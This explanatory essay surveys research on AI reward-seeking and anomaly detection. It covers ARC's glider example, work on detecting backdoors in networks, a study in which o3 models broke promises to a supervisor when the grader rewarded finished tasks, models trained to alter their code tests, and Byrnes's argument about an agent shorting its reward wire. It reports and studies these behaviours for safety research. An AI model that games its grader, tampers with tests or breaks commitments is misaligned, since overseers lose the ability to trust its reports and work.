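The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to say in general what makes a positive measurement genuine. It proposes trusting a reading only if it arises for the usual reason. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. In the example, scientists cannot see the grid and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires in 0.1 per cent of time steps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about 0.0001 per cent of the time, but this happens a hundred times more often. The scientists therefore suspect that something travels from A to B.

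The scientists train a model to predict the readings, then look inside it for an explanation of the extra coincidences. The explanation is roughly that a glider sometimes forms, and nothing gets in its way before it has passed both sensors, A and B. When A and B next fire in this pattern, the scientists check whether both parts of the explanation were true that time. If one glider passed A and a different glider passed B, the readings look normal but the usual explanation does not apply.

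In real cases, the coincidences have several explanations. Another pattern, or a machine built to fool the scientists, may cause a few of them. ARC therefore suggests looking for an explanation that accounts for nearly all of the coincidences in the training data, say 99.9 per cent, but not for the new case. If one exists, the new reading is suspect. A careless version of this rule rejects every reading, because every new case has some rare feature, and one can always add "and that feature is absent" to the explanation. ARC hopes to exclude such additions when the argument does not need them.

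ARC's idea closely resembles Millikan's Normal explanation. Both explain past cases that went well and count a new case as proper only if the same explanation holds. But Millikan's theory requires a mechanism that selection favoured for its success, while ARC's needs only a pattern in a model's predictions. Millikan's theory also allows successes to be rare, as with the beavers, whereas ARC's threshold requires explaining nearly all the coincidences in the training data.

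In the approval example, the usual explanation of an entry is that Lund read the work, judged it good and pressed the key. A forged entry does not have this explanation. Neither does an entry Lund makes under the influence of a drug, because her judgement did not come about in the usual way. Ruling out the drugged entry is an advantage over theories that stop at the judgement.

The rule is so strict that it can reject real gliders. If a machine in the grid began to produce them, they would pass both sensors, but the rule would reject them because of their unusual origin. ARC's possible remedy is to look for the latest common cause of the two readings, which is the glider itself rather than whatever produced it. ARC is not sure that this can work. If it did, Lund's drugged approval would now count as genuine, because the latest common cause of her key press and her smile is her judgement,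 whether or not a drug produced it. Whoever uses the method has to decide how much of the history behind a judgement belongs to the usual reason.

Later researchers tested a broader version of the idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained detectors on the models' activity during easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the prompts with Bob-like names among harder questions.

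The best method, which could also use the unlabelled test cases, reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on one model but 0.791 on another. On the first model it scored 0.926 even when the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer were the same, so it did not depend on a difference in the output. No detector worked on every model and task. Detection was often much easier on an earlier version of the data, which used only the names Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors were responding to the name. A probe that seems to detect a way of reasoning may therefore be detecting only a label that accompanies it.

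Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether trusted examples can explain an output. They make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how each change affects that output and the outputs on the trusted examples. If the outputs rise and fall together, they probably depend on the same mechanism. The researchers tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a network. Across seven attacks on image classifiers, it had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. On several types of backdoor in language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98.

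A forged approval may be harder to catch than a backdoor. R reads a forged entry the same way as a genuine one, so nothing unusual has to happen between the log and R. A detector could find the anomaly only in other parts of the system, such as those that represent how the entry came about, and would find nothing if the system had no such representation.

### What the grader rewards

Language models may know a good deal about how people train them, so researchers can test them by changing the models' beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether models follow their developers and users or the grader, an automated process that scores their outputs. The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that described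 what the grader rewards and what somebody else prefers. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants would be a poor test, because a capable model may recognise the test and act accordingly.

They made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader prefers a coding style f and the users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. If each rate is the proportion of answers in which that copy uses f, then

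gap = rate when the grader prefers f − rate when the users prefer f.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must describe the grader and users as disagreeing, because in early trials they described only one party's preference and the models tended to assume that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

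The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and the check mostly succeeded. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points in one comparison. However, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other copy's said that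 the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before reading any of the documents, the late model already broke the promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The result is good evidence that the late model's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward, and it held up in a second test about falsifying records. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

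Models that had learned to cheat gave a similar result. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models with rewards they could earn by altering the tests of their code. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than how to alter them.

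In the study's tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the o3 models wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. One model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Without that reason, both its choice and its stated concern for users would have suggested a goal about users.

Internal evidence can fill some of this gap. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers altered the activity that seemed to represent the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that this activity helped steer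 it.

None of this settles how far along the chain such a goal reaches. The documents described a conflict between the grader and the developers, but not one between the grader's verdict and the recorded score. A further test could make one copy of a model believe that a fault records high scores for answers the grader rejects. The recorded score would be the better candidate for the goal if the model began to write those answers, and the verdict would be if it kept writing what the grader favoured. The method also assumes that the word "grader" in the documents connects with the model's own concept of whatever scores it. Højmark and colleagues list this assumption, which is itself about reference, among their uncertainties.

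### The button and the wire

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has made a more specific prediction about which link in the chain a learner will come to want. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall, and a wire runs from the button to the agent's reward circuit. Byrnes expects the agent to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it can, but not to open the wall and short the wire, even if it fully understands buttons and wires. In his view, agents of this type come to want noticeable things in the world that have usually come just before a reward.

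This happens because the agent updates its estimate of an action's value only after trying it. Suppose that, under the learning rule from the mouse and cheese example, each error moves an estimate halfway toward the reward received. After many presses, the agent values pressing the button at about 1. It has never shorted the wire, so it values that at 0 and chooses the button. If it then shorts the wire by accident and receives a reward of 10, the error is 10, the estimate rises to 5, and the agent chooses the wire from then on. Byrnes compares this to an addictive drug, which someone may not want to try even if they understand exactly how it works.

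The prediction depends on the agent judging plans by values it has already learned. An agent that judged them by the reward it expected would compare a reward of 1 with a reward of 10 and choose the wire. A critic of Byrnes also thought the prediction held only for a narrow range of intelligence. A dull agent might enjoy videos of the button, a smarter one would care about the button itself, and one slightly smarter still would look behind the wall. The critic suggested that people's attachment to the real world came from evolution rather than from learning within a lifetime. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would get no reward after watching a video, and so would learn that the video was not the real thing. He did not claim that this makes such agents safe, since one that wants a button pressed may do great harm to reach it.

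A test would need an agent that keeps learning, has wired up a button in other tasks, and has never shorted its own reward wire. Researchers would then let it choose between the button and the wire. On Byrnes's view, it should choose the button at first and switch to the wire after being made to short it once. Researchers would also disconnect the button while the agent watches. If the agent still wants the button pressed, at least until it learns from the missing reward, then the button was not just a way of getting the signal. The CoinRun critic gives the prediction modest support, because it valued the place by the wall where the coin had always been, but that agent ran on through the wall and had no chance to tamper with its reward.

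If Byrnes is right and the system can see Lund press the key, the key closure K becomes a stronger candidate for its goal than her judgement or the hidden log. A system that never sees a key would form its goal around something else it could notice, such as a grateful reply. The prediction applies less clearly to language models that stop learning before anyone uses them, because they get no later rewards that could correct a goal formed around the wrong thing.

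### An interest in the score

Tampering is often easier to recognise than to explain. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means), compares six language models as detectors. The best had an AUROC of 0.962 over all the examples. The four stronger detectors detected reward tampering almost perfectly and did worst on a small group of cases in which a system exploited its environment. A detector that correctly flags an edit to a log has identified the action but not which of several possible goals led to it.

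The same is true outside the laboratory. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents in one incident seemed mainly concerned with how a scorer worked. A student who studies the marking scheme may want a high mark, a university place that depends on the mark, or a better idea of what her teacher values. Højmark and colleagues similarly distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. Their measurements do not separate the two, because both models do what they think the grader rewards.

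To separate the person from the signal, researchers would have to break the connection between the score and whatever it might be useful for, and make sure the system has the information that this connection is broken.

| What the interest in the scorer serves | The interest should fade once the system learns that |
|---|---|
| The score itself | nobody calculates a score any more |
| Avoiding changes to the system | the score no longer affects its training |
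| Finding out what the developers want | the developers will answer its questions directly |
| Lund's approval | Lund never sees the score and does not care about it |

A lasting interest in the scorer is harder to interpret than one that fades. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. Similarly, a system that keeps studying a scorer after the score has lost its purpose may have a goal about the score, or it may have a habit that training never corrected. To help distinguish the two, researchers could replace the scorer with one that works differently. If the system found a new way to raise its score, that would be better evidence of a goal than if it repeated the old method, provided the new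 scorer served none of the other purposes in the table.
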